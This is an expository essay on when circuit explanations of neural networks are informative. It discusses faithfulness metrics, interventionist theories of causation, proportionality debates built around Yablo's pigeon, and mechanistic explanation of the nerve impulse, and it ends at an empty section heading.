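# When a Circuit Explanation of a Neural Network Is Informative: Triviality, Causal Grain and Parsimony

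## What a circuit claim says, and why the whole model scores perfectly

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a neural network do and how they together produce its behaviour. One of its main products is the circuit, a part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. To test a proposed circuit, they usually disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. But the complete network gets a perfect faithfulness score on every task, and naming the complete network explains nothing. Philosophers of science encountered similar problems about causes and explanations earlier, and their work helps clarify what else a circuit needs.

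### Networks as graphs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises those numbers through a stack of layers. A layer typically contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while the MLP works on each position separately and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLPs read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their output back into it. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

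We can draw all this as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph. Heads and MLP layers are the usual nodes, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), but other groups have used whole layers or single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses neurons, and counts the same neuron at two positions in the text as two nodes.

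The behaviour also has to be defined, in practice by a set of inputs and a number to read off the output. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used pairs such as "The parents", which calls for *are*, and "The parent", which calls for *is*. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each agreement sentence in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. "The agreement circuit" may therefore be several circuits, so a claim about one of them has to include the inputs used to define it.

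### Three ways to disable a component

An ablation replaces a component's signal with some other value. Zero ablation, the simplest kind, replaces it with zeros. But zero isn't a neutral value for later components, and it may push them into states they never reach in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average signal over a set of inputs. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses the component's signal on one other input. For example, the network might run on "The parents" while the ablated components send the signals they would have sent for "The parent".

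The last two methods keep the network closer to its ordinary states, and they also remove less. Miller and colleagues explain that these methods delete the information that varies across the inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If every input is a sentence that stops just before its verb, the ablation removes only the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and preserves the information that a verb comes next. A circuit tested this way has to supply only the subject's number, while under zero ablation it would also have to supply the rest of the grammar.

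A researcher can also choose whether to ablate a node, which changes what every later component receives from it, or a single edge, which changes what only one later component receives. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the circuit.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, to find important components. Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with *Paris* and "The capital of Germany is" with *Berlin*. One stores the signals from the France run, then repeats the Germany run with one component's value replaced by its value from the France run. If the answer changes to *Paris*, that component carried information that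 the model uses to choose the city.

### The faithfulness score

Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers normalise them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this ratio, and Arora and colleagues use the same one with mean ablation:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

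To get the circuit score, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the logit difference. For the fully ablated score, the researcher ablates every component in the graph. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on the agreement task, the fully ablated model 0, and the circuit 3.6. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.9. Subtracting the fully ablated score matters when the ablated model already gives the right answer a higher logit. If it had scored 1.0, the same circuit would have recovered 2.6 of a possible 3.0, for a faithfulness of about 0.87.

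The ratio is not a percentage of anything inside the network, so 0.9 does not mean "90 per cent of the mechanism". In an invented example, only four attention heads affect the score, and their effects add up. Head A contributes 2.6, B 1.6, C 0.4, and D, which favours the wrong verb, −0.6.

| Heads left running | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| A, B, D | 3.6 | 0.90 |
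| A, B | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| A, B, C, D | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Leaving out D makes the circuit better at the task than the model it comes from. This also happens in real networks, sometimes on a large scale. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) covers sentences whose openings suggest a reading that later words may overturn. Its two circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48, which puts the second about three and a half times as far above the baseline as the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding every part that affects it, helpful or not. For someone who wants to explain what the model does, D belongs in the circuit and the target is 1, so a higher score is a mismatch.

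### Why the whole graph always scores 1

If the circuit is the entire graph, there is nothing outside it to ablate, so the circuit score equals the full model score. The numerator and denominator of the ratio are then equal, and faithfulness is 1. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, so it holds for every task and every kind of ablation, even in a network with random weights, as long as the full and fully ablated scores differ (otherwise the ratio is undefined).

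This result is well known in the field. Wu and colleagues define the best possible score as 1 because the entire graph yields it, and Miller and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call the entire network "trivially optimal". In the invented case above, the full set of four heads is the only set that scores exactly 1, so a search for the most faithful circuit, with no limit on size, would return all four. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, warn that the same can happen for next-token prediction in general. A method for finding circuits may mark the whole model as important, in which case the researcher learns nothing new.

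The obvious remedy is to take size into account. Mueller and colleagues use each method to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges up to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They measure the area under that curve and the area between the curve and the line at 1; for the second measure, zero is best. Every method scores 1 at full size, so methods can differ only at smaller sizes. This is a sensible way to rank methods, but it doesn't settle how small a particular circuit has to be to be informative.

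Another check, recommended by Barez and colleagues, is to compare the circuit with random sets of components of the same size. If a random tenth of the network does as well as the chosen tenth, the choice was uninformative. This comparison can't test the whole network, because the only set of that size is the network itself. At the other extreme, Arora and colleagues found agreement circuits of about 200 neurons that came close to perfect faithfulness in a model with eight billion parameters. That result is surprising, and it could have turned out otherwise.

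A small, faithful circuit may not be the only one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many circuits may reach a given score, and that a faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Researchers therefore also test for completeness (the circuit includes every part the model uses) and minimality (it includes no others).

### Causes as difference-makers

Ablation rests on interventionism, a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* summarizes the theory as saying that one variable causes another if and only if the value of the second would change under some intervention on the first. We can therefore look for causes by changing one variable and watching whether another changes.

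Not every change counts as an intervention. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so a falling barometer predicts bad weather. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention because it cuts the needle's link to the air pressure, and the needle's position then no longer predicts a storm. An intervention must also influence the effect only through the variable being changed. If patients recover because receiving a pill raises their hopes, then handing out pills is a poor test of the drug inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the full conditions: the intervention alone fixes the value of the cause, influences the effect only through that cause, does not itself result from something that influences the effect by another route, and leaves the effect's other causes unchanged.

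These conditions are hard to meet in medicine, but a researcher can come very close to meeting them in a neural network by overwriting one number and letting the network recompute those that depend on it. Critics call the theory circular because it defines causes by interventions, which are themselves causal. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this is a real difficulty for a theory of what causal claims mean, but not for a theory of how to test them, as researchers do with ablation.

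Interventionists measure the size of an effect by holding background conditions fixed and comparing the outcome when the cause is set to one value with the outcome when it is set to another. The faithfulness formula is a ratio of two such differences, and its numerator is the difference the circuit makes when everything else is ablated. This is an unusual background, and because networks are not additive like the four invented heads, a component may behave differently in a mostly disabled model than in a working one. A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. To test whether the behaviour depends on the circuit in the intact model, a researcher needs a separate experiment that ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running.

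Woodward bases his account of explanation on his account of causes. To explain an outcome is to answer what-if questions by showing how it would have differed had its causes been different. When a knee strikes a table and an ink bottle tips over, the blow explains the spill because the bottle would otherwise have stayed upright, and we can give this explanation without citing a law of physics. By this standard, "the whole network produces the plural verb" is a very poor explanation. We can infer from it only that ablating everything would remove the preference for the plural, not what would happen if one head failed or the subject moved further from the verb.

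Anyone with a network's complete list of weights can answer every what-if question about it by making the change and running the model again. Counting answers is therefore not enough to judge an explanation. Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Someone who reruns the model learns what happens after each change, but not which differences mattered. Interventionists have tried to solve this problem by requiring proportionality, meaning that a cause should have enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

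### Three kinds of triviality

The simplest way to make a circuit claim trivial is to include the whole model in the circuit. Limiting the circuit's size gives some protection against this, but not against a researcher defining a variable by the effect it is meant to explain. Suppose someone groups all the internal states that lead the model to write *are*, calls the group "the plural state", and claims that the plural state causes the plural verb. Interventions confirm this perfectly, because putting the network into the plural state makes it write *are*. The explanation has a single variable, so it is as small as an explanation can be, but it only repeats what it is meant to explain. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, attributes this problem to interventionism itself, which places too few constraints on the choice of variables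 and so can favor explanations that are nearly empty.

In other cases, the explanation matches the network only because of the mapping between them. A researcher may propose an algorithm (find the subject, read off its number, choose the verb) and then look for a function that translates the network's activations into the steps of that algorithm. If the function can be arbitrarily complex, it can compute the subject's number from activations that merely record the words of the sentence. The match will be excellent because the function itself carries out the algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that a network that runs an algorithm will align with it, but alignment does not prove that the network runs it. They also cite a result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. The same risk applies to causal abstraction, the formal theory of when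 a simple model and a detailed one respond alike to matching interventions.

For the parts of a nerve impulse, the GPT-2 circuit that predicts names, the bracket checker and the network that finds the largest number, the main danger is an explanation that keeps everything. For the pigeon trained to peck at red and the feature that links gender to verb number, the main issue is how someone chose the variable. Small logic networks and untrained language models show what a permissive mapping can do. The Dallas-to-Austin circuit involves all three problems, because the choice between heads, neurons and learned features determines what there is to keep, define or map.

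## A pigeon trained to peck at red: how coarse a cause should be

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red objects of any shade and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet object and pecks. Did it peck because the object was scarlet or because it was red? The philosopher Stephen Yablo asked this in his 1992 paper *Mental Causation*, and his pigeon became the standard example in a debate about how much detail a cause should have. Both answers pass the interventionist test, since changing the object from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking, and so would changing it from red to another colour. Most people still prefer "red", because any other shade of red would have had the same result.

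The debate began with the question of how mental states cause actions. When a monkey reaches for something, we can cite its intention to reach, or the exact neural state that realised the intention on that occasion. If the neural state is enough to produce the movement, the intention seems to contribute nothing more. One response, described in the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, is that the neural state is too specific to be the cause of the reach, because a slightly different one would have led to the same movement. Similarly, someone explaining why a language model wrote *are* after "The parents" can cite that particular noun or its plural number.

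Yablo called a cause with the right amount of detail proportional to its effect. Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, restate his test, which uses "screening off". Being red screens off being scarlet, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the object had been red without being scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself, and no version with less detail screens it off. Being red passes this test because it screens off being scarlet and being crimson, and being brightly coloured does not screen it off. The pigeon might have ignored a bright object of another colour.

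Philosophers disagree about whether "the scarlet colour caused the pecking" is false or just a worse explanation. Fang and Zhang read Yablo as saying the claim is false, while Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reads him as allowing that a causal claim can be true without being proportional. Woodward thinks the claim is true but leaves out something we want to know. He also thinks causes can be more or less proportional.

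### Proportionality, specificity and stability

Woodward gave an interventionist version of the requirement in 2010, known as condition (P). It requires a description of the cause to give accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur, and only that information, so that every change in the value of the cause comes with a change in the effect.

To apply (P), we have to decide what the alternatives to "scarlet" are. A variable with the values *scarlet* and *not scarlet* wrongly suggests that the pigeon would ignore a crimson object. A variable with a separate value for every shade is accurate, but it distinguishes scarlet from crimson even though the pigeon responds to both in the same way. A variable with the values *red* and *not red* avoids both problems.

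Woodward also judges causes by their specificity and stability. A specific cause gives fine control over its effect. The usual example is from biology, where both a stretch of DNA and the cellular machinery around it affect how an organism develops. Interfering with the machinery has broad effects, whereas different changes to the DNA sequence have different results, so the DNA is the more specific cause. A stable relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. The link between red and pecking is not perfectly stable, since it fails in the dark or if the pigeon wears a blindfold.

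### A score for proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, used information theory to measure these properties. Entropy, written H, is a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which learning the value of one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Gebharter and Eronen measure proportionality as

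PROP = I(Y;X̂) / H(Y,X̂)

Here X is the cause, Y is the effect, and H(Y,X̂) is their joint entropy. The hat means that we calculate the quantities under interventions on X, which removes any correlation due to a common cause of X and Y. Gebharter and Eronen assume that these interventions produce each value of X as often as it ordinarily occurs.

The score runs from 0 to 1. It falls if we remain uncertain about the effect once we know the cause, or about the cause once we know the effect. These two uncertainties correspond to the two parts of (P), and a variable that satisfies both parts perfectly scores 1.

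Suppose the pigeon sees four shades equally often: scarlet, crimson, cyan and green. It pecks half the time, so the effect has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with a value for each shade has an entropy of 2 bits. The shade determines whether the pigeon pecks, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The joint entropy is 2 bits, because the response adds no information beyond the shade. PROP is therefore 1/2. The variable *red*/*not red* has only 1 bit of entropy. Its mutual information and joint entropy with pecking are also 1 bit each, so its PROP is 1. Gebharter and Eronen obtain the same two scores in an abstract example with this structure.

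They measure specificity by dividing the same mutual information by the entropy of the effect alone, I(Y;X̂) / H(Y). The result is the share of our uncertainty about the effect that knowing the cause removes.

| Cause variable | Entropy of cause | Mutual information | Joint entropy | PROP | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each shade separately | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red / not red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
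| scarlet / not scarlet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The last variable does badly on both measures because an object that is not scarlet is crimson a third of the time, and the pigeon pecks at crimson too. So we can't tell from "not scarlet" whether the pigeon will peck, or from a peck whether the object was scarlet.

### Why red has no more causal power than its shades

Gebharter and Eronen reject the view, held by some philosophers, that higher-level causes are autonomous, meaning that they have powers, or provide explanations, that their lower-level realisers do not. The PROP scores seem to support that view, but PROP is symmetric. It counts what we can learn about the cause from the effect as well as the reverse, while causal power runs only from cause to effect. They argue that we should look at specificity to find out which variable gives more control.

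On that measure, *red*/*not red* can score as high as the individual shades but never higher. An object can't change from red to not red without changing its shade, so the coarse variable influences the pecking only through the fine one. Information can be lost in this process but not gained. The same is true of any coarse variable whose value depends entirely on a finer one, including an intention that depends on a brain state.

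Gebharter and Eronen extend the argument to explanation. If a good explanation lets us answer what-if questions about the effect, the best cause to cite is the one that gives the most information about the effect, which may not be the most proportional one. One of their numerical examples can be applied to a half-trained pigeon that pecks at scarlet 80 per cent of the time, at crimson 50 per cent, and at cyan and green 20 per cent each. *Red*/*not red* is slightly more proportional than the four separate shades (a PROP of 0.085 against 0.069). But it is less specific (0.158 against 0.195) because it doesn't distinguish scarlet from crimson.

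With the fully trained pigeon, both variables have a specificity of 1. "Red" is then no worse an explanation than the exact shade, and Gebharter and Eronen accept autonomy in this weak sense, but they doubt that such ties are common. Christian List and Peter Menzies had argued that most higher-level causes act the same however they are realised, which would make them at least as proportional as their realisers. Gebharter and Eronen reply that a very small difference between realisers is enough to break this pattern, such as a mental state leading to another with probability 0.7 when one neural state realises it and 0.69 when a different one does.

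Gebharter and Eronen's argument about causal power is convincing, but specificity can't replace proportionality as a guide to which causes we should cite. In a deterministic network, the complete set of activations determines the output and so has a specificity of 1. The whole graph's perfect faithfulness poses the same problem. PROP, by contrast, gives the complete set a low score, because knowing that the model produced *are* leaves nearly all of its activations unknown. They also set aside practical reasons for preferring a coarse explanation, such as that it is easier to understand or applies to more cases. Those reasons matter a great deal to researchers who already have every weight in a network.

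### Objections to proportionality

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in *Against Proportionality* (2012), considered a numerical cause X that determines a numerical effect Y. X values of 3 and 22 both make Y equal 6, and other values of X lead to other values of Y. If X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees, and notes that the example also counts against the second part of (P). A function that gives the exact value of Y for every X is not a poor explanation merely because two inputs share an output. PROP still penalizes such a function, giving it a score of 0.75 when there are four equally likely inputs and two of them share an output.

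Franklin-Hall raises two objections to the requirement. She first takes (P) literally and constructs a variable with two values, *scarlet* and *cyan*. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the values of the cause match the values of the effect exactly, as (P) requires. We can do the same for any event that has a cause by describing the actual cause as finely as we like and choosing one equally fine alternative under which the event would not have happened. So on this reading, (P) gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". PROP doesn't help either, since *scarlet*/*cyan* scores 1 on the trials where it applies.

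*Scarlet*/*cyan* seems wrong because it leaves out all the other colours. Franklin-Hall suspects that defenders of proportionality also want a cause variable to be exhaustive, covering every circumstance in which the effect would or would not occur. This makes *red*/*not red* better than *scarlet*/*cyan*. But a real pigeon would also peck for other reasons, perhaps if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values *red or food or tickling or stimulation* and *none of these* is even more exhaustive. By this standard, we should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by saying there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. No ecologist would accept that explanation, and it gives us very little idea of what happened.

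To check this against the measure, let the variable *trigger*/*no trigger* have the value *trigger* whenever anything is present that would make the pigeon peck. Knowing its value tells us whether the pigeon pecks, and vice versa. The entropy of the cause, the entropy of the effect, their mutual information and their joint entropy are therefore all equal, so PROP is 1 whatever the frequencies, provided that the pigeon pecks on some trials and not on others. Specificity is also 1. But *red*/*not red* no longer has a PROP of 1 when tickling can also make the pigeon peck. If half the objects are red and someone independently tickles the pigeon on one trial in ten, its PROP is about 0.61. If the tickling happens on half of all trials, its PROP is about 0.21.

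A nearly empty description thus scores higher than the explanation everyone prefers. Entropy depends on how often a variable takes each of its values, not on how long its definition is. "Whatever triggers pecking" has just two values, even if listing the triggers would take pages, whereas measures based on description length penalize a long list.

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could prevent this overshooting. The link between red and pecking depends on light and a working visual pathway, while the link between food and pecking may depend on moving air to carry the smell. A variable that combines the triggers needs all these conditions at once, so it is less stable than "red". But we can write the conditions into the variable, making it *red in good light with a working visual pathway, or food with moving air*, and so on for every trigger. No scientist would use this description,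 even though it has two values, covers every possibility, and its link to pecking holds under any background conditions because the variable already includes them.

The remaining remedy is to limit which variables interventionists may use. One option is to require variables to pick out natural properties, but Franklin-Hall suspects that we would decide which properties are natural by looking at whatever science already uses. Another is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. She finds this too dependent on the tools of a particular time, and it fits badly with fields such as astrophysics, where we can manipulate very little.

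### Replies to Franklin-Hall

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that she has the wrong kind of exhaustiveness in mind. For an interventionist, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. *Red*/*not red* includes everything we could learn from *scarlet*/*cyan*, because making an object cyan is one way of making it not red, and it includes much more. *Trigger*/*no trigger* leaves out some of what we could learn from *red*/*not red*. To set the variable to *no trigger*, an experimenter has to change the colour and also make sure that nobody tickles or feeds the pigeon, so we can't infer that changing the colour alone would have been enough on this occasion.

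Blanchard therefore limits exhaustiveness to alternatives that exclude one another. An object can't be both scarlet and cyan all over, so an explanation in terms of its colour should cover both colours. The explanation doesn't need to cover tickling, because a pigeon can be tickled while it sees red.

This removes the reason for preferring the trigger variable, but a tie is still possible. Blanchard breaks it with another principle he calls Specificity, which has nothing to do with fine control over an effect. If one explanation adds independent possibilities to another, and intervening on the added factors would not have changed the outcome, we should prefer the narrower explanation. "It pecked because it saw red or someone tickled it" suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck. Nobody tickled the pigeon, so preventing a tickle would have made no difference, and "it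 saw red" is the better explanation.

The principle gives the right answer here, but it relies on a prior judgement about which factors are separate. A red stimulus might be a red tile or a red shirt, whose colours are independent of each other. Blanchard answers that "a red stimulus" refers to the particular object in front of the pigeon. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* raises the worry that, without some more metaphysical ingredient, his principle would still treat many ordinary causes as mere lists of possibilities. Blanchard also restricts his account to single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the triggers is a perfectly good answer. Most circuit claims are general too, since they concern a behaviour across many inputs, so his defence applies best to explanations of what a model did with one prompt.

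Woodward accepts that *scarlet*/*cyan* and Shapiro and Sober's function are counterexamples to (P), and he replaces it with (P*). Under (P*), we first decide which effect to explain, then prefer the causal claims that more fully represent how that effect depends on its causes, without implying dependence that doesn't exist. *Scarlet*/*cyan* does badly because it omits crimson, green and every other colour. Shapiro and Sober's function does well because it gives the whole pattern of dependence, and (P*), unlike (P), doesn't require each value of the cause to have its own value of the effect.

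He answers the overshooting objection by distinguishing a variable from its values. Scarlet and cyan are values of one variable because a single object can't have both colours at once. Redness, tickling and electrical stimulation belong to separate variables because an experimenter can set each one independently. They also act through separate pathways, so a blindfold would stop red objects from causing pecks but leave the effect of tickling unchanged. A causal graph with an arrow from each variable can represent this difference. If we lump the triggers into one variable, we get only one arrow and can no longer say what the blindfold would do. (P*) therefore favours the separate variables over the lumped one.

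This is a better answer than a ban on long definitions, because it shows what we lose by lumping. It is harder to apply to a neural network, where a researcher can set every neuron separately. If independent control were enough to make two things separate variables, we would have to describe a network neuron by neuron, and any coarser explanation would count as lumping.

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance helps with this. A detailed set of variables is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given a coarser set, if three things are true:

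- interventions on the coarse variables change the effect;
- interventions on the detailed variables also change the effect;
- once we fix the coarse variables, any further changes to the details that are consistent with those fixed values make no difference to the effect.

Once we know that an object is red, its exact shade is conditionally irrelevant to whether the pigeon pecks. Likewise, once we fix a gas's temperature and other thermodynamic variables, the positions and speeds of individual molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Detailed states that realise the same coarse state must also all have the same effect before we can ignore their differences, and only experiment can show that they do.

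Woodward concludes that when conditional irrelevance holds, the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one. Gebharter and Eronen also accept this weak kind of autonomy, and they point out that it follows from specificity alone. If the coarse variable gives some information about the effect and the details add none, the coarse and detailed variables are equally specific. In their view, (P*) abandons proportionality because it drops the ban on irrelevant detail and requires only as much information as possible about the effect.

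Many defenders of high-level explanation wanted more than a tie with low-level explanation. Woodward gives them part of what they wanted by requiring an explanation to show how the effect depends on its causes. Physics may determine every movement of the stock market, but nobody has explained a crash until they have identified what it depended on and how. Nobody can write down that explanation in terms of physics, so the economic one is the only one available. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can rerun the model. A researcher who prefers the coarse description of a network needs another reason, such as its being shorter or easier to apply to new inputs.

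Fang and Zhang offer a reason to prefer "red" outright. They use causal feature learning, a machine-learning method that builds coarse variables out of fine ones. The method starts from a set of detailed states, such as all hues from 0 to 360 degrees. For each hue, we ask how likely the pigeon would be to peck if we intervened to produce it. We then group all the hues with the same probability, and only those. For Yablo's pigeon this yields two groups, red and not red. Each group has what Fang and Zhang call a determinate intervention effect, meaning that pecking is equally likely whichever hue in the group the intervention produces. The best variable is the coarsest one whose groups all have this property.

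*Scarlet*/*not scarlet* fails because the pigeon pecks at some objects that aren't scarlet but not others. *Scarlet*/*cyan* and *red*/*not red* both have determinate effects, but *red*/*not red* is coarser. Fang and Zhang argue that the coarser claim is then strictly more informative. If we know that the pigeon pecks at red objects and no others, we can infer what it would do with scarlet and with cyan, but we can't infer anything about crimson from a claim about scarlet and cyan. They therefore give a reason to prefer the coarser variable, whereas Woodward only permits it.

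The grouping method depends on the space it starts from. A space that contains only hues will never produce a variable that includes tickling. If we add food, tickling and brain stimulation to the space, every combination that makes the pigeon peck goes into a single group, and the method returns *trigger*/*no trigger*. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which possibilities belong together in the space, and Blanchard's and Woodward's point about separate factors still helps with this. The method also separates possibilities whose probabilities differ even slightly. For the half-trained pigeon, it would put scarlet and crimson in different groups, and it would do the same if their probabilities were 0.7 and 0.69.

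None of this settles how to treat a variable that merely accompanies the real cause. The survey gives the example of a coin that makes a particular sound when it hits the floor. The coin's size and shape explain the sound, but its value is so closely correlated with them that the sound seems to depend on the value too. If a government doubled the coin's face value without changing the metal, the sound would stay the same. To tell the two variables apart, we have to intervene on one while holding the other fixed, even though they always vary together in ordinary circumstances.

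### The effect has a grain too

The calculation for the pigeon assumed an effect with two values, pecking and not pecking. If the pigeon instead pecks hard at scarlet, gently at crimson, and not at all at cyan or green, the effect has three values and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The four-valued shade variable then has a PROP of 0.75, while *red*/*not red* drops to 0.67, because we can't tell from "red" how hard the pigeon will peck. A variable with the values *scarlet*, *crimson* and *neither* scores 1. Gebharter and Eronen give an example in which the effect has a separate value for each of four detailed causes. The fine-grained cause then scores 1 and the coarse one 0.5, which reverses the order found for a coarse effect.

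Asking whether "red" is at the right level therefore makes no sense until we know what we want to explain. Woodward admits that our interests play a role here, since we choose the effect, but he thinks every theory of explanation has to allow for this. Once we have chosen an effect, the facts determine which differences in the cause affect it.

In a neural network, this choice of effect can determine how fine an explanation has to be. If the effect is which verb form gets the higher logit, the subject's number may be all that matters, and the difference between "The parents" and "The cousins" may be conditionally irrelevant. If the effect is the exact logit difference, almost any change of noun will alter it slightly, and a method that groups only states with identical effects will produce nearly as many groups as inputs. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how large a difference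 counts. They can then test a coarse variable such as *singular*/*plural* by holding the subject's number fixed, swapping in activations from other nouns, and measuring how much the output still varies. Causal feature learning does something similar with images. It can search pixel values for the coarse variable, such as a red traffic light, that makes a self-driving car stop. But the circular "plural state" described earlier would pass the swapping test automatically and score 1 on both PROP and specificity. To rule it out, researchers have to define which activations count as plural without looking at the verb, then check whether that definition works on sentences they did not use to find it.

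## The nerve impulse: which parts belong to a mechanism

A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. It travels down the axon, the long fibre that carries signals to other cells. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the spike in the squid's giant axon. The equations predicted that the spike would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Philosophers have used this case to ask what a model needs besides accurate predictions to explain how something works. The pigeon example raised the problem of how finely to describe a cause. Here we also have to decide which of the many things inside a cell belong in the explanation.

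The main equation adds up the currents that cross the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current an experimenter injects. The other terms are a flow of sodium ions, a flow of potassium ions and a small leak. Each flow depends on how easily the ions can cross (the conductance) and on how far V is from the voltage at which their net flow stops. The quantities m, h and n vary between 0 and 1, and three more equations describe how they change with the voltage. When the voltage rises, m grows quickly, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which stops the sodium flow, while n grows, so potassium flows out and the voltage drops again.

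Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know what made the conductances change. They pictured charged particles moving inside the membrane, four of which had to be in place before potassium could cross, hence n⁴. But they chose the exponents and rates to fit their measurements, and they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the particles, since equations of a very different form might have fitted equally well. Other researchers later discovered ion channels, which are proteins in the membrane with pores that open and close.

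### Describing a phenomenon and explaining it

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, call a model phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but leaves out the causal structure between them. Their example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps to explain why it popped. It can't explain why gases expand when we heat them, because that is what the law states. To explain that, we need to describe how the molecules move.

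The same distinction applies to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. They do more than redescribe the spike, since they divide the current into sodium and potassium flows and show how the timing of the two produces the spike's rise and fall. But they only describe the changes in conductance, and explaining those changes requires the ion channels. Similarly, a formula could predict exactly when a language model will choose the wrong verb form without providing any information about its attention heads.

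Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the standard definition of a mechanism in 2000: entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. For the action potential, the entities include ions, channels and the membrane. Their activities include opening, closing and flowing, and their organisation is where they are and the order in which they act. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. A cell contains one mechanism for firing and others for repairing its membrane or making proteins, so we can't list a mechanism's parts until we have said what it does.

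### Craver's test for parts

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can change the part. Sodium channels pass this test because blocking them with tetrodotoxin stops the axon from firing, and making the axon fire opens them.

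The test can exclude side effects. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) imagines a cell whose membrane vibrates slightly whenever a chemical signal arrives, without affecting the cell's response. The vibration perfectly predicts the response, but preventing it would not change the response.

The second half of the test causes a problem for anyone who accepts Woodward's definition of an intervention. On that definition, an intervention on one variable may affect another only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that nobody can intervene on a whole and meet this condition. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when someone touches them. The touch makes certain cells release potassium ions, the cells lose pressure, and their tissue collapses.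 The folding consists of these changes, so we can't make a leaf fold without changing some of them directly. The touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, much as low air pressure is a common cause of a falling barometer and a storm. If so, Craver's test, taken strictly, implies that no mechanism has any parts.

Bert Leuridan avoids the difficulty by treating the relation between part and whole as a kind of causation. But then parts and wholes cause each other instantly, which most philosophers of mechanism reject. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead use the difficulty as evidence. They call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once. They think that if interventions on the whole are unavoidably fat-handed, and part and whole also pass Craver's test, the best explanation is that the part belongs to the mechanism.

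### The 2021 revision

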